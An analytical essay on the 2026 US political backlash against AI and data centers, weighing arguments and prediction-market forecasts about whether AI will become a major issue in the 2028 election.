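Democrats then became more critical of AI. The Associated Press's *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026) described the party's possible presidential candidates responding to public anxiety in September. The research firm Upswing studied nearly 30,000 X posts and 3,868 press releases from 21 of these possible candidates between 1 January and 15 October. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that their mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases. Only jobs and the economy came up more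 often than technology in the releases.

Some of that increase had little to do with AI, because Upswing counted posts about technology in general, and many were about phone bans in schools. Upswing did the work for Reset Tech, which campaigns for regulation and has an interest in showing that politicians want it too. Politicians can also post about an issue without committing to act on it, so a promise in the 2028 platform would be better evidence than thousands of posts. Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, argued in September that the party had done little to turn public anger into a recognisable platform, except partly on data centers.

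Republicans were more divided. In Wyoming, Chuck Gray won a House primary after running ads that promised to "stop data centers", and in Wisconsin the Republican candidate for governor attacked his opponent as "data center David Crowley", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium. These positions put them at odds with President Trump, who promoted data centers and the AI industry.

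Trump softened his tone on AI during the autumn, but his position on regulation changed little. In September he called fears about AI "a hoax" and told voters that they would be "backwards and poor" without data centers, Cupp writes. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He cannot run in 2028, and the next Republican nominee could take a very different position.

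AI company leaders shifted their positions further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. By August 2026 he was saying he had overstated the potential damage, according to The New Republic. In September he called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed mandatory outside testing and government power to block risky training, but not a general pause.

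These proposals could weaken the backlash by giving voters some of the regulation they want. They could also strengthen it, because warnings about AI are more convincing when they come from people who sell AI. Nathaniel Persily, the Stanford law professor, told the *Newsweek* event that executives' public warnings had reinforced people's anxieties. Rules on testing new models would not lower electricity bills or stop construction, so they would not satisfy many opponents of data centers.

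It is hard to say whether the backlash would last longer if the parties split over AI or if both opposed data centers. If Democrats oppose AI and Republicans defend it, politicians will have a reason to keep raising the subject, but Republican voters may follow their leaders and start accepting data centers, leaving local opponents with fewer allies. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the 2026 local votes. If both parties turn against data centers, restrictions will be easier to pass, but the issue will give voters less reason to choose one candidate over another.

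Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, thinks either party could become the anti-AI party. In an unusual alliance, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both used keynote speeches at a conference in September to demand a stop to AI and its data centers, according to The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026).

### Why some writers expect it to fade

The best argument that the backlash will fade is that it may not be about AI. In *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real*, Yglesias (2026) wrote in February that opponents of data centers are worried about local effects. If he is right, the anger should end where developers deal with noise, water and power bills, and not spread to chatbots or AI companies. The polling on people's reasons partly supports him, since complaints about bills, water and the power grid were far more common than fear of harm from AI. But he wrote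 before opposition rose sharply over the summer and before the November ballot results.

*What the public really thinks about AI* doubts that most people are hostile to AI, because two-thirds of the public expected it to have positive or neutral effects on American life. The result depends heavily on how neutral respondents are counted. Grouping them with positive respondents in the poll that McGuire cites would produce a 54% majority, although only 26% of voters had positive feelings about AI. The article also accepts that a financial crash or mass unemployment caused by AI would make the backlash grow.

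Another reason for doubt, according to a Manifold user, is that AI, unlike abortion, has no single-issue voters. The user also thought AI was not yet a good subject for demonising the other party. Few people seem to choose candidates mainly because of AI, but some residents have organised petitions and campaigns against data centers. These residents may be the beginning of an issue public, or they may stop once the local project is cancelled.

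Marginal Revolution relies on a comparison with social media, which is the hardest argument for the other side to answer. Residents can block data centers locally, but critics of AI products face the same obstacles as critics of Facebook did, so the backlash could succeed against data centers but not against the products.

### Why others expect it to grow

McGuire makes the most detailed case that the backlash will grow. He notes that two studies found AI capabilities doubling about every four months, and calculates that the best models will be 250 times more capable by the 2028 election. He expects voters to feel the effects through lost jobs, more dangerous hacking, AI-assisted surveillance and war. He thinks these changes will make a policy of almost no federal regulation politically impossible.

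The weak point in McGuire's argument is the step from what AI can do to how people vote. A model that is 250 times more capable will not necessarily eliminate 250 times as many jobs, and people may blame employers or politicians for the jobs that are lost. Faster progress could also make AI more popular by producing medicines and cheaper services. The argument does explain why polls from 2026 may be a poor guide to opinion in 2028, since most voters had not yet experienced the changes McGuire predicts.

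Persily's reason depends less on how fast the technology improves. He told The Atlantic in *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that many Americans, judging from the past 20 years of technology, doubt they will be among AI's winners. Because they are judging the industry by its record, a visible benefit such as lower household costs might change their minds, but better advertising would not.

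Others expect the backlash to follow earlier cycles of reform. Brookings argues that people welcomed cars, television and the internet, then demanded government action as problems accumulated. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, compared the backlash to the decades of political conflict that followed the Industrial Revolution. "I think we're just seeing the beginning of AI driving election cycles," he told the *Newsweek* event. These comparisons suggest that regulation eventually comes, but they give little help in predicting whether it will come by 2028 or decades later.

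Some people who want the backlash to fade expect it to grow. Yglesias reports that several AI executives privately told him anti-AI populism would be a major issue in 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by September, AI companies most feared losing control of the politics. Executives know the technology well, but they also read the posts and news stories about their industry, so they may overestimate how much voters think about it.

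A writer can doubt the present backlash and still expect a much larger one. *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, published in Yglesias' Slow Boring, suggested that concern about AI might overshadow many of today's issues by 2028. These views are compatible if people were angry mainly about buildings in 2026 but would be angry about jobs in 2028.

### What forecasting platforms predicted

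Forecasters expected AI to become a higher priority for Americans, though they came to expect a smaller rise. In August 2025, Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) forecast that 19.3% would name the issue in response to Gallup's unprompted question in January 2028. By July 2026, the forecast had fallen to 11.7%, based on 96 forecasters. One reason Metaculus lists for a lower figure is that all technology issues together had stayed below 0.5% over the previous three years. Even 11.7% would put technology level with immigration and the cost of living in Gallup's July poll.

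Manifold users gave high odds that AI would rival abortion as an issue in 2028, but the odds depended on the test. In March 2026, they gave an 83% chance on *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue*. Its creator will judge the result from a mixture of campaign talk, interest-group money and political conversation. In May, users gave a 60% chance that AI would rank at least as high as abortion on Gallup's unprompted question.

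The Gallup version is less demanding than it sounds. No more than 1% of Americans named abortion in any month from January to July 2026, so AI could match abortion by gaining about a point. Either the 60% forecast is probably too low or the Metaculus forecasters are probably expecting too much. The two forecasts come from small groups on different sites, which have not had to reconcile their numbers.

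A harder test is whether AI will be among voters' five most important issues before the 2028 election, judged by how many people call each issue extremely or very important. Manifold gave this a 66% chance in February 2026, while Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, offered to bet at 45%. Both estimates look high after the midterms. In AP-NORC's October ratings, AI was 29 points behind the war with Iran and 50 behind the economy. AI would probably reach the top five only if there were a crisis or large job losses, or if several other issues faded at once.

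### What should change each side's mind

If Yglesias is right, opposition will fall where developers remove the local burdens. If a company pays for its own power, uses little water and still loses the vote, people must object to something else. Several results like that, in towns with different politics, should persuade sceptics that hostility to AI itself matters. A state law that restricts AI products and survives for two years should also persuade them, because it would show that opponents can do more than block buildings.

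People who expect the backlash to grow should lower their forecasts if unemployment rises and companies openly give AI as the reason, but voters still don't treat AI as a priority. On McGuire's account, rising unemployment that companies attribute to AI is what would be most likely to produce a backlash. They should also reconsider if local groups stop gathering signatures in 2027, when no midterm campaign will keep data centers in the news.

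Some results should change neither side's forecast much. Another wave of angry posts after a scandal is likely whether the backlash is growing or fading, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A poll in which large majorities want regulation is also about equally likely in either case. Harbath found that 81% of voters considered it essential or important for 2028 candidates to have a clear plan on AI regulation and jobs, but they did not have to rank that plan against anything else.

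Gallup's January 2028 poll will be more useful, because it comes ten months before the election and McGuire's four-month doubling should have had time to affect people's lives. If AI has kept improving at that rate and fewer than 1% of respondents still name technology, it will be hard to argue that AI will be the election's most important issue. If the share is near the 11.7% that Metaculus forecasters expected, sceptics will no longer be able to say that voters are preoccupied with other issues.
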